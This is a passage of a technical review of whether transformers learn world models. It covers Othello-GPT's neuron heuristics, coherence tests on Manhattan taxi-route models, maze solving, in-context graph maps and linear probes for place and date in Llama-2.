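In 2024, Lin and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer how Othello-GPT computes the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board. They found an MLP neuron in the second layer that follows a simple rule. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The rule is often right. Suppose Black plays A4, at the left edge, with white discs on B4 and C4 and a black disc on D4. The two white discs flip, so A4, B4 and C4 are all black when White moves next. The neuron doesn't need input about whether D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four squares that hold discs from the start. It does need input about whether anyone has played B4, which attention heads in the first layer pass on. If nobody has, a first-layer neuron suppresses the second-layer one.

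But the rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours. If B4, C4, D4 and E4 are all white, F4 is empty, and A4 is legal only because of a diagonal, nothing in the row flips, yet the neuron still pushes three white discs towards "yours". Lin and colleagues found that after such a misfire the network needs more layers to reach the right colours, but usually does so in the later ones. In many games, the board state read by a probe changes back and forth over the first five layers, which is what we would expect if rules kept correcting one another. The rule also applies only to this part of the board, so the same arrangement one row up needs other neurons.

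For the second half of the computation, the network has to recognise the patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern is a straight line made up of an empty square, then one or more of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own. An 8×8 board has 1,036 such patterns. Lin and colleagues treated each MLP neuron as an on/off detector and found that neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99, and 90.6% with a score above 0.9.

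The true coverage is probably higher. The 1,036 patterns include 76 for moves to the four centre squares, where no move is legal. If the neurons detect none of these, they cover about 81% of the other 960 at the strict threshold and 98% at the looser one.

Switching off pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average, though it barely affected other moves. Switching off pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability of the matching move by 15%. The last-layer neurons seem to lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because all legal moves are equally likely in the random training games and the network has to even out its predictions.

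Some neurons respond mainly to the move number. The move number helps predict which moves are legal, because corner moves are impossible at the very start and become more likely to be legal later, but a procedure that worked from the board would not need it. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network uses a bag of heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a short general algorithm.

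### Legal moves before the board

If Othello-GPT always computed the board first and the legal moves second, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final output matrix to every layer to find the earliest layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves.

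From about move 30, the network sometimes found the legal moves before it had the whole board right, and this happened more often as the game went on. The network may not need the whole board to find the legal moves, but the result was similar when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make each legal move playable. They suggest that simpler rules work late in the game, when most empty squares are surrounded by discs and are more likely to be legal moves.

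The network still uses its internal board representation in these positions. When Nanda and colleagues edited that representation after move 30, the average error against the edited board was 0.112, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They conclude that Othello-GPT probably has several circuits for the same task. They also suggest that early layers may make a rough prediction, which later layers refine using the board.

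Errors also become more common late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, which rose to 7.1% by move 58. This is a stricter test than the 0.01% error rate reported earlier, which counts only the network's top choice. An exact procedure would be as reliable at move 58 as at move 5. But the increase doesn't prove that the network uses a bag of heuristics, because an approximate general algorithm could also get worse as games get longer.

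### Describing neurons with decision trees

Lin and colleagues studied a few neurons closely. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh and colleagues, automates the search with decision trees. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether E2 holds one of the player's own discs. Using at most four questions per prediction, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in layer 5.

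To test whether the neurons do what the trees describe, Singh and colleagues chose, for each square, two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons that matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with control positions where only the other one did. The table shows how often the move's probability collapsed, averaged over the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block.

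| Probability of the move fell below | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons are clearly selective, but in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them. The contrast was weaker for the 12 playable squares near the centre. Singh and colleagues take the remaining probability as a sign that the network has other mechanisms their method missed. Some of the undescribed neurons may follow rules too long for a tree with four questions, and others may not follow discrete rules at all.

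In 2025, Jim Maar identified global "flip" circuits in Othello-GPT that carry changes in a disc's ownership from one move to later ones. This is evidence against a pure bag of heuristics, which would divide that job among many local rules. If one mechanism does it across the whole board, Othello-GPT would be a mixture of general and local mechanisms.

### Why eight layers cannot replay a game

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update the board one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that doing so for a full game would require about 60 layers.

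Attention to earlier moves doesn't remove the problem. Which discs a move flips depends on the colours just before that move, and these depend on earlier flips. A component that calculated flips exactly would therefore need its own earlier results as input, which a transformer can't provide in a single pass. For example, if the network completes the board at layer 5 at every position, layer 5 at the current move can use only what earlier positions contained after layer 4, before their boards were complete.

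The network therefore has to work with partly processed information about the past. One way to do this is to use rules that are probably right and that later layers can correct. A collection of such rules may be close to the best that a network of this shape can do. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read the board with a linear probe even from a one-layer Othello-GPT, which has no room for a series of updates.

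A general algorithm can be hard to tell from a bag of heuristics when its steps run in parallel. A program that finds legal moves may consist of a few nested loops, but the processor running it performs a long series of local checks. If the processor performed all the checks at once, an observer would see many small, separate tests and no loops.

A better criterion is whether a short description can generate all the rules. The pattern neurons meet it fairly well, because one sentence describes all 1,036 patterns and the network detects most of those that matter. The A4 rule does badly because the rules of Othello don't imply it. The network therefore seems to get from the board to legal moves by a general rule written out case by case, and from moves to the board at least partly by rules of thumb.

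### Exact answers from shallow networks

A network with limited depth can sometimes compute states exactly instead of using rules of thumb. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers track the state of a finite automaton. It defines a shortcut as a way to compute every state exactly with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the sequence length, $T$. A network can do this by combining the effects of tokens before applying them to any state. In the switch example, "flip, flip" and "wait, wait" both leave the switch unchanged. The network can combine neighbouring tokens in one round, combine the resulting pairs in the next, and so on. Eight tokens take three rounds and 100 tokens take seven.

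Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate $T$ steps of any finite automaton with a depth proportional to $\log T$. For many automata, a constant depth is enough. The exceptions include tracking the order of five objects through arbitrary rearrangements, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. These results offer little help with Othello because the $\log T$ construction needs a network whose width grows with the number of states, and Othello has an astronomical number of positions.

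In experiments with 19 automata and sequences of 100 tokens, the best of 20 training runs reached over 99% accuracy on every automaton. But networks trained on the switch problem with data in which flips and waits were equally common on average did worse when flips became rarer or more common. They seem to count the flips and then check whether the count is odd, like the hand-built network described earlier, so they fail on counts they rarely saw in training.

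Recurrent networks, which update a state token by token, kept perfect accuracy in these tests. So did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write down intermediate states and to favour recent tokens. Writing down each state gives a transformer a new pass through its layers for every update, so its depth no longer limits the number of updates it can make.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

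The same training task can also produce different mechanisms. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. They labeled every step with the correct resulting order, so the experiment shows how networks can track a state but doesn't test whether they learn to do so from prediction alone.

Probes and activation patching showed no sign of step-by-step simulation. Some models combined rearrangements in the way Liu and colleagues had described. If $a_t$ is the rearrangement at step $t$, then position $t$ holds after layer $\ell$ the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ steps:

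$$h_{t,\ell}=a_{t-2^\ell+1}\cdots a_t$$

Other models first computed the parity of the order, meaning whether reaching it takes an odd or even number of swaps. With three objects, this rules out three of the six possible orders. The models then used a version of the pairwise method to choose among the other three.

Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which mechanism a model learned. Pythia models that had already learned to predict text tended towards the purely pairwise method, but training them on parity first switched them to the parity-based one. The parity models generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training. They still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full order wrong, which suggests that the heuristic and the rest of the mechanism fail separately. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that the real mechanisms are probably more complex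 than either description.

### Arithmetic by overlapping hints

Arithmetic is a useful comparison because it has well-known general procedures, such as subtracting column by column. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a procedure in four language models, including Llama 3 8B, and found a "bag of heuristics" instead. When the model reads "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron contributes a little, and together they make 158 the most likely answer.

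About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a type of heuristic they had defined. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons that matched several features of a problem lowered accuracy much more.

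Problems the model got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics, on average, than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of them. On the problems it got wrong, though, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, which is how one would expect a sum of imperfect rules to fail.

The result may depend on how the models tokenise numbers. Llama 3 8B treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which hides the digits that the column method needs. Nikankin and colleagues also tested only answers that the models gave immediately, without written working. A finite set of local patterns can cover every legal move in Othello, but the researchers argue that no such heuristic is likely to generalise to all arithmetic results.

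### Whether heuristics exclude a world model

A network can rely on heuristics and still have a world model, if having a world model means representing a state and using it. The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis is about how the network computes that state. In Othello-GPT, heuristics seem to contribute to an accurate board representation that later layers use. Lee and colleagues also found that the codes for different squares share a common structure, so the heuristics produce their results in a fairly uniform format.

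Local rules conflict with stricter definitions of a world model. If a world model has to recover every state and transition, a rule that works only in common positions will eventually fail that requirement. The chess experiments are consistent with this, since an opponent that searched for weaknesses could force illegal moves from networks that almost always played legally. A definition that requires a compact model also excludes separate rules for each row of the board, even if together they never make a mistake.

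Lin and colleagues proposed examining Othello-GPT's rare illegal predictions to see whether they occur in positions that its rules handle badly. They also proposed training networks of different sizes. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters, enough to store many separate rules, whereas a much smaller network might have to share rules between squares or make more errors.

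## Coherence: whether predictions fit one consistent map

A model's predictions are coherent if a single set of states and transitions accounts for all of them. A network that relies on local rules can be right nearly all the time and still make predictions that contradict each other. Its predictions after one list of turns may imply that a street runs north from a corner, while its predictions after another list ending at the same corner imply that no such street exists. Probes and edits examine one state at a time, so they can succeed on a network whose predictions are incoherent.

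### Almost right about the next token

Coherence is easiest to test when the world is a finite automaton, with a fixed list of states and transitions. Illegal tokens lead to a "reject" state with no way out, and a sequence is valid if it never reaches that state. Othello is a finite automaton with an enormous number of states. A street map is a smaller one, with corners as states and turns as tokens.

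Vafa and colleagues prove that exact next-token prediction amounts to full recovery of such a world. This holds because a continuation is valid if each of its tokens is legal at its position, so a model that allows exactly the legal tokens at every step also allows exactly the valid continuations, of any length. A model with 99% legal predictions, however, has not necessarily recovered about 99% of the world.

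A model can make correct predictions in nearly every state of a game without any information about the board, as a simplified version of Connect-4 shows. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for $n$ discs, until the board is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever moves have been played. If $n=1{,}000$ and every combination of column heights counts equally, no column is full in $(1000/1001)^7$, or 99.3%, of states, and the model's predictions are exactly right in all of them.

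### Compression and distinction

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, points to a better test. For any two states in an automaton without redundant states, at least one continuation is valid from only one of them, but the difference may take several tokens to appear. In one of the Connect-4 examples, two boards share about $8.8\times10^{27}$ continuations of 29 moves, even though four well-chosen moves are enough to tell them apart.

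In a small example, a walker starts at corner 1 of a street with four corners, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Each token is a step east (E) or west (W). Corners 2 and 3 both allow either step, so the next token can't distinguish them. The sequence EE can, because it is valid from corner 2 but runs off the end of the street from corner 3.

Vafa and colleagues call the set of shortest distinguishing continuations the Myhill-Nerode boundary. If $L^W(q)$ is the set of continuations that the world allows from state $q$, the boundary between $q_1$ and $q_2$ is

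$$\mathrm{MNB}^W(q_1,q_2)=\{a_1\dots a_k\in L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2)\;:\;a_1\dots a_j\in L^W(q_1)\cap L^W(q_2)\ \text{for all } j<k\}$$

For continuations of up to three steps, the boundary between corners 2 and 3 is just EE, and in the other direction, between corners 3 and 2, it is WW. A model has a boundary too, which depends on the continuations it allows after each of two sequences, one leading to $q_1$ and the other to $q_2$. Let $B_W$ be the world's boundary and $B_m$ the model's. Let $D_W$ be the set of all continuations, shortest or not, that the world allows in the first case but not in the second, and $D_m$ the same set for the model. Two scores compare the boundaries:

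$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B_W\cap D_m|}{|B_W|}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap D_W|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The distinction test computes both for sequences that lead to different states. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, so there are no real differences between them, and precision is 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

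Suppose a model of the street has learned one local rule: allow every step except a fourth E in a row. The rule never forbids a legal step, because nobody can walk east four times in a row on this street. For continuations of up to three steps, four pairs of sequences give these scores:

| Test | First sequence | Second sequence | World's boundary | Model's boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
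| Compression | E (corner 2) | EWE (corner 2) | empty | empty | precision 1 |
| Compression | EEEWE (corner 4) | EEE (corner 4) | empty | E | precision 0 |
| Distinction | E (corner 2) | EE (corner 3) | EE | EE | precision 1, recall 1 |
| Distinction | EEEW (corner 3) | E (corner 2) | WW | EEE | precision 0, recall 0 |

The model counts steps east since the last step west, which sometimes coincides with tracking the corner. Longer continuations reveal more of its errors. With four steps, the boundary in the third row gains EWEE and WEEE. The model allows both continuations after either sequence, so recall falls from 1 to one third.

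### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to a real street map. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and wrote a route for each ride as a starting intersection, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end token. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each state pairs a current intersection with a destination, so there are about 21 million states.

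They trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route:

- shortest paths, with 120 million tokens and an 89-million-parameter model;
- "noisy" shortest paths under 50 random patterns of traffic delay, with 1.7 billion tokens and a 1.5-billion-parameter model;
- random walks through the streets, with 4.7 billion tokens and another model of 1.5 billion parameters.

The models did very well on the usual measures but scored much lower on coherence. For new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest. A linear probe on the last layer could usually identify the current intersection.

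| Training routes | Top prediction is legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

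The random-walk model almost always distinguished between different states, but for half of the states its predictions differed between two routes to the same state. It scored 100% on this second measure, called compression, when the test covered only the next turn.

To see what map the predictions implied, Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes from each model and fitted streets to them. They kept the intersections in their true places and used real streets whenever possible. Where a route turned and no street exists, the procedure added one, up to half a mile long, to whichever intersection made the largest number of the following turns valid. The random-walk model's map contained streets marked "northwest" that ran east, and many that would need bridges to cross others. The procedure could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes to the map within its limits on the length and number of streets.

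Scattered mistakes might produce such a map even if the model had the right one. To test this, the team corrupted correct routes at the model's own error rate and fitted streets to them. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's real streets, so the model's errors must have more structure than random mistakes.

The practical effect appeared when the team forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced at random, the share of the shortest-path model's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so about a third of routes would include a detour at that rate, and nearly every detour seems to have led to an illegal turn later. With 10% of turns replaced, only 8% of its routes were valid. For the random-walk model, 97% of routes were still valid with half of the turns replaced, and 74% with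 three quarters replaced.

### Why random walks teach more

A driver taking shortest paths rarely heads away from the destination, so a model can predict such routes well without information about most of the streets at each corner. Random walks reach the same corner from every side and leave it in every direction. This is a plausible reason for the difference, but the models also differed in size and amount of data. The fairest comparison is between the two large models. The one trained on noisy shortest paths did far worse than the random-walk model, even though it was trained on 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its data and the random-walk model on 4.7 billion in a single pass. The kind of route therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training, although the random walks included about three times as many distinct routes.

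Part of the gap comes from the tests themselves. Recovery requires a model to allow every legal turn, but a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. With noisy shortest paths, earlier turns also carry information about the traffic, much as chess moves do about a player's skill. Two routes to the same corner can then justify different predictions, which the compression test counts as an error. The detour test avoids both problems because it checks only whether the model's chosen turns are legal.

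More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer on six passes through the random walks. It got a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of its routes were valid when three quarters of turns were detours. Adding a training objective, predicting the network's own next activations, raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

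### Othello boards and seating plans

The two copies of Othello-GPT from the original experiment show the same contrast. The copy trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on recall. The copy trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When one move in ten was replaced by a random legal move, 97% of games remained valid for the copy trained on random games, compared with 5% for the copy trained on championship games.

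The high scores matter for the dispute about heuristics because researchers found local rules, such as the A4 neuron, in the network trained on random games. Heuristics that correct for one another's errors can evidently produce coherent predictions on nearly all sampled boards. However, sampling can miss rare errors, such as the illegal moves that a hostile opponent caused the chess networks to make.

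Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models with a seating puzzle. Three people sit in three seats, and the state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow. For example, "A sits in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" each leave the same two arrangements, so a coherent model should accept the same further statements after either one.

GPT-4 answered every puzzle correctly when the statements fully determined the arrangement. On partly specified puzzles, its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56, even though it could reason in writing before each answer. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the best compression score of the eight models, 0.53. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

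### How strict the tests are

To score compression, the puzzle test tried up to five further statements for each pair, and one inconsistent answer failed the pair. A model that judged each statement independently and was right 84% of the time would score about the same as GPT-4 (0.21). A moderate rate of ordinary mistakes can therefore produce a low score, even if the model has no fixed but muddled picture of the seats.

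The taxi test sampled 30 complete routes for each pair, so rare slips could explain low scores there too. They probably don't explain the shortest-path model's score, which was 0.10 with 30 routes per pair and only 0.14 with 10. If the slips were independent, the score with 10 routes would have been about 0.46.

A further difficulty is that a trained network gives every token some probability, so the tests need a minimum below which a turn counts as forbidden. The main results use 0.01. On a smaller sample, other choices gave very different scores:

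| Minimum probability | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

In the bottom row, the model allows almost everything, like the Connect-4 model with its seven equal guesses, so agreement between sequences is not evidence about the map. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that no model recovers the map at any threshold. But the random-walk model looks much more coherent at 0.0001 than at 0.01, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either threshold. The 0.50 in the main results shouldn't be taken to mean that half of the map is wrong.

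People would probably fail this test too. Someone who has lived in Manhattan for years would probably contradict herself at least once in several hundred questions about which turns are possible, and a single contradiction is enough to fail. Yet few people would conclude that she has no map of the city in her head. Coping with a closed street is a fairer test. Most drivers who know an area find another way, while the shortest-path model usually doesn't. The Othello network trained on random games also shows that the original standard is attainable.

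The tests apply only where researchers can describe the world as a finite automaton, which excludes planetary motion and most of what people write about. The inductive bias probe mentioned earlier is one attempt to test models beyond this limit.

### Mazes in the prompt

The taxi models had to store one fixed map in their weights, but a network that solves mazes has to build a new map from each prompt. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers trained on text that lists, in random order, the open connections between cells, then gives the start, the target and the shortest path.

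In their best model, linear probes could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from the activations at a single token, the one that marks the start of the path. The outer walls are always there, so probes get those right without any information from the network. The probes worked best at the second of twelve layers. On new 6×6 mazes, 99.2% of the model's paths reached the target, but only 84.0% stayed within the corridors. On full 7×7 mazes, which were larger than any in its training data, 98.4% reached the target and only 29.7% stayed within the corridors.

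Ivanitskiy and colleagues made no edits, so they could not tell whether the model used the maze that the probes found. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) made such edits in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, using two new models that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Each connection in the prompt ends with a semicolon. Attention heads in the first layer copy the two connected cells to that semicolon, which then holds one piece of the map. The team used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections, then switched those features on or off.

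Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make a model draw its path through a wall. Switching a feature off was less effective. One of the models failed whenever a prompt listed more connections than its training mazes had, because it had learned a separate code for each position in the text. Yet adding a connection directly to its activations changed its path correctly in 35% of cases. So this model could plan paths through some mazes that it could not read correctly from the prompt, which a behavioural test alone would have missed.

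### A grid made of unrelated words

Large language models also seem to build maps from a prompt, without training on the task. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a 4×4 grid and took a random walk between neighbours. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the list of words visited. After enough steps, the model put most of its probability on words next to the current one on the grid.

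To look inside, they averaged the activations for each word over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a long enough prompt, the plot showed the grid. They measured the fit with the Dirichlet energy

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means that neighbours have similar activations. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly circle remained in the two main directions and the new order appeared in the next two.

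In 2026 Andy Arditi objected that the model may only be copying. Induction heads are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. A long enough walk would include every neighbour of every word, so the model could predict the next word by copying, without a map. Park and colleagues had found that simple memorisation was a poor match for the accuracy curve, but induction heads accumulate evidence more gradually than that form of memorisation.

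Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for evidence to distinguish the two explanations. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words. At an equal mix, both layouts appeared in the activations, along perpendicular directions. They would have expected copying to produce one blurred layout. They also added five times the average difference between grid and ring activations to the activations on a ring prompt. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

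In another test, Kowalyshyn and colleagues took the last token's activations from a grid prompt and inserted them into a ring prompt. This raised the probability of grid neighbours that had never occurred together in the ring prompt, which they treat as evidence against copying from the prompt. The evidence seems weaker than it looks, because the grid prompt probably contained those pairs, and an edit at a late enough layer simply transfers that prompt's answer. They conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph operate side by side. A map-like layout may also be of limited use outside the walk itself. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could apply such layouts after a change of task and found that they struggled to do so.

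### Consequences for moves never seen

A person who learns that "left" undoes "right" can fill in parts of a map without visiting them. If left from room 2 leads to room 1, then right from room 1 must lead to room 2. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether networks draw such conclusions. They built worlds of 1,024 states whose moves obeyed a rule of this kind, then trained networks on 95% of the moves. They tested the networks on the remaining 5%, all of which could be deduced from the rule and the training moves.

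They compared two ways of training on the same two-step paths. In each path, move $a_0$ leads from state $s_0$ to $s_1$, and move $a_1$ leads from $s_1$ to $s_2$. In next-state training, the network receives $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1$ and predicts $s_2$. In compositional training, it receives only $s_0,a_0,a_1$, so it must predict $s_2$ from the combined effect of both moves.

With next-state training, both transformers and recurrent networks predicted the moves seen in training perfectly but did no better than chance on the others. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help. Compositional training averaged 96% accuracy on unseen moves for three kinds of rule: one move undoes another, two moves give the same result in either order, or two moves in a row equal a third. Neither method worked for rules such as "four lefts bring you back to where you started". When the current state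 is part of the input, a network can store every move as a separate fact, and the training task doesn't reward it for connecting them.

Accuracy also fell as the number of inference steps grew. Suppose forward and right give the same result in either order, and the training data show that forward from 1 leads to 0, right from 0 leads to 2, and right from 1 leads to 3. It follows in one inference step that forward from 3 leads to 2. If one of those facts is missing and has to be inferred first, the conclusion takes two steps. Networks trained compositionally on two-step paths got 95% of one-step conclusions right, 49% of two-step conclusions and 15% of three-step conclusions. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy on two-step conclusions to 95%.

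In a simulated apartment, transformers that saw every intermediate image during training (next-state training) picked the right view after an unseen move about half the time, only slightly more often than a baseline that shifted the pixels. Hiding the intermediate images (compositional training) raised accuracy to 83% for moves that undo each other and 93% for moves whose order doesn't matter. Next-token prediction may still produce a coherent map. Lists of Othello moves and taxi turns leave out the intermediate states, so in that respect they resemble compositional training. Next-state training is closer to video, where every frame shows the scene, and to text that names each person or place along the way.

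Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect when they fine-tuned language models on facts about 512 renamed people. After training on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models completed about 1% of unseen facts correctly. After training on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", they got 73% of unseen grandparents right. Neither wording taught the models to infer "Ines's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Ines". Parents often have several children, so "child" doesn't simply reverse "parent". In an artificial family tree where every parent had exactly one child, a compositionally trained network got 99% of such reversals right, but a 10% chance of a second child lowered that to 63%.

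## Places and dates in language models

The Manhattan models had to learn a map from routes alone. Large language models learn from ordinary text, which often mentions places and dates but rarely gives coordinates. Researchers can still compute a city's approximate latitude and longitude from a language model's activation on the city's name. They can also use activations on other names to compute dates, such as the year a historical figure died, a song came out or a newspaper ran a headline.

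This claim is about what a probe can decode. A model could pass the test and still output the wrong coordinates when prompted for them, because producing the right digits takes further computation. It could also not use the encoded coordinates when answering other questions, such as which country a city is in.

### A map from the names of places

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, put together six lists of names with known locations or dates. They ran each name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and through smaller Pythia models, and saved the residual stream at the name's last token after every layer. If the rows of $A$ are these activations and the rows of $Y$ are the true coordinates or dates, the weights of their linear probe are

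$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\ \lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises errors. The second penalises large weights, which limits how much the probe can memorise. This method is called ridge regression.

They scored the probes on held-out names with $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always gives the average location or date scores 0. The table shows the results from about 60% of the way through the layers.

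| Names | Number | Probe predicts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | location | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | location | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | location | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
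| New York Times headlines, 2010–2020 | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. Adding a hidden layer to the probe made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Asking for the location in the prompt didn't help much either, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy. The Llama-2 models did much better than the Pythia models, probably because Llama-2 had trained on about seven times as much text.

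### Coordinates or country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce such a map from a network that encodes no coordinates. Suppose the activations have a separate direction for each country. The probe can then learn to compute

$$\text{latitude}\approx\sum_c \varphi_c\,m_c$$

where $m_c$ is 1 if the place is in country $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varphi_c$ is the country's average latitude. This puts every place at the centre of its country. The network supplies only the country, and the probe learns the geography from its own training labels.

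Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gave every place in the worldwide list the average location of its true country and got an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the Llama-2 probes. For historical figures, the century of death alone gives an $R^2$ that rounds to 1.00. High scores on these lists are therefore weak evidence that a network represents anything finer than countries and centuries.

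Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probes relied on country labels rather than coordinates by training them without any places from one country and then testing them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for coordinates, because labels for regions larger than a country could have the same effect.

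Leaving out a whole continent is a harder test, because the probe can't rely on neighbouring countries. When Barenholtz did this with Llama-2 7B and Pythia 2.8B, the predictions were worse than always giving the average location. The probes still predicted years of death slightly better than always giving the average year when whole periods were left out.

But another of his results suggests that Llama-2 encodes more than country labels. He removed everything from its activations that a linear function of the country could predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, the new probe's predictions correlated at 0.55 with true latitude, compared with 0.35 for the original probe's. The original probe probably made less use of this finer information because placing a location in the right country reduces its error far more.

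### Rough maps from word counts

Writers tend to mention nearby places together, so simple word counts contain some geographic information. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities with latent semantic analysis, a method that uses only which words occur together. Louwerse and Benesh did the same for Middle-earth in 2012, using *The Lord of the Rings*. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that the language models of the time encoded little more geographic information than Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it.

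Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They didn't test fixed word vectors on their own lists, but Barenholtz did, with the results below.

| What the probe reads | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
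| One fixed vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2 7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

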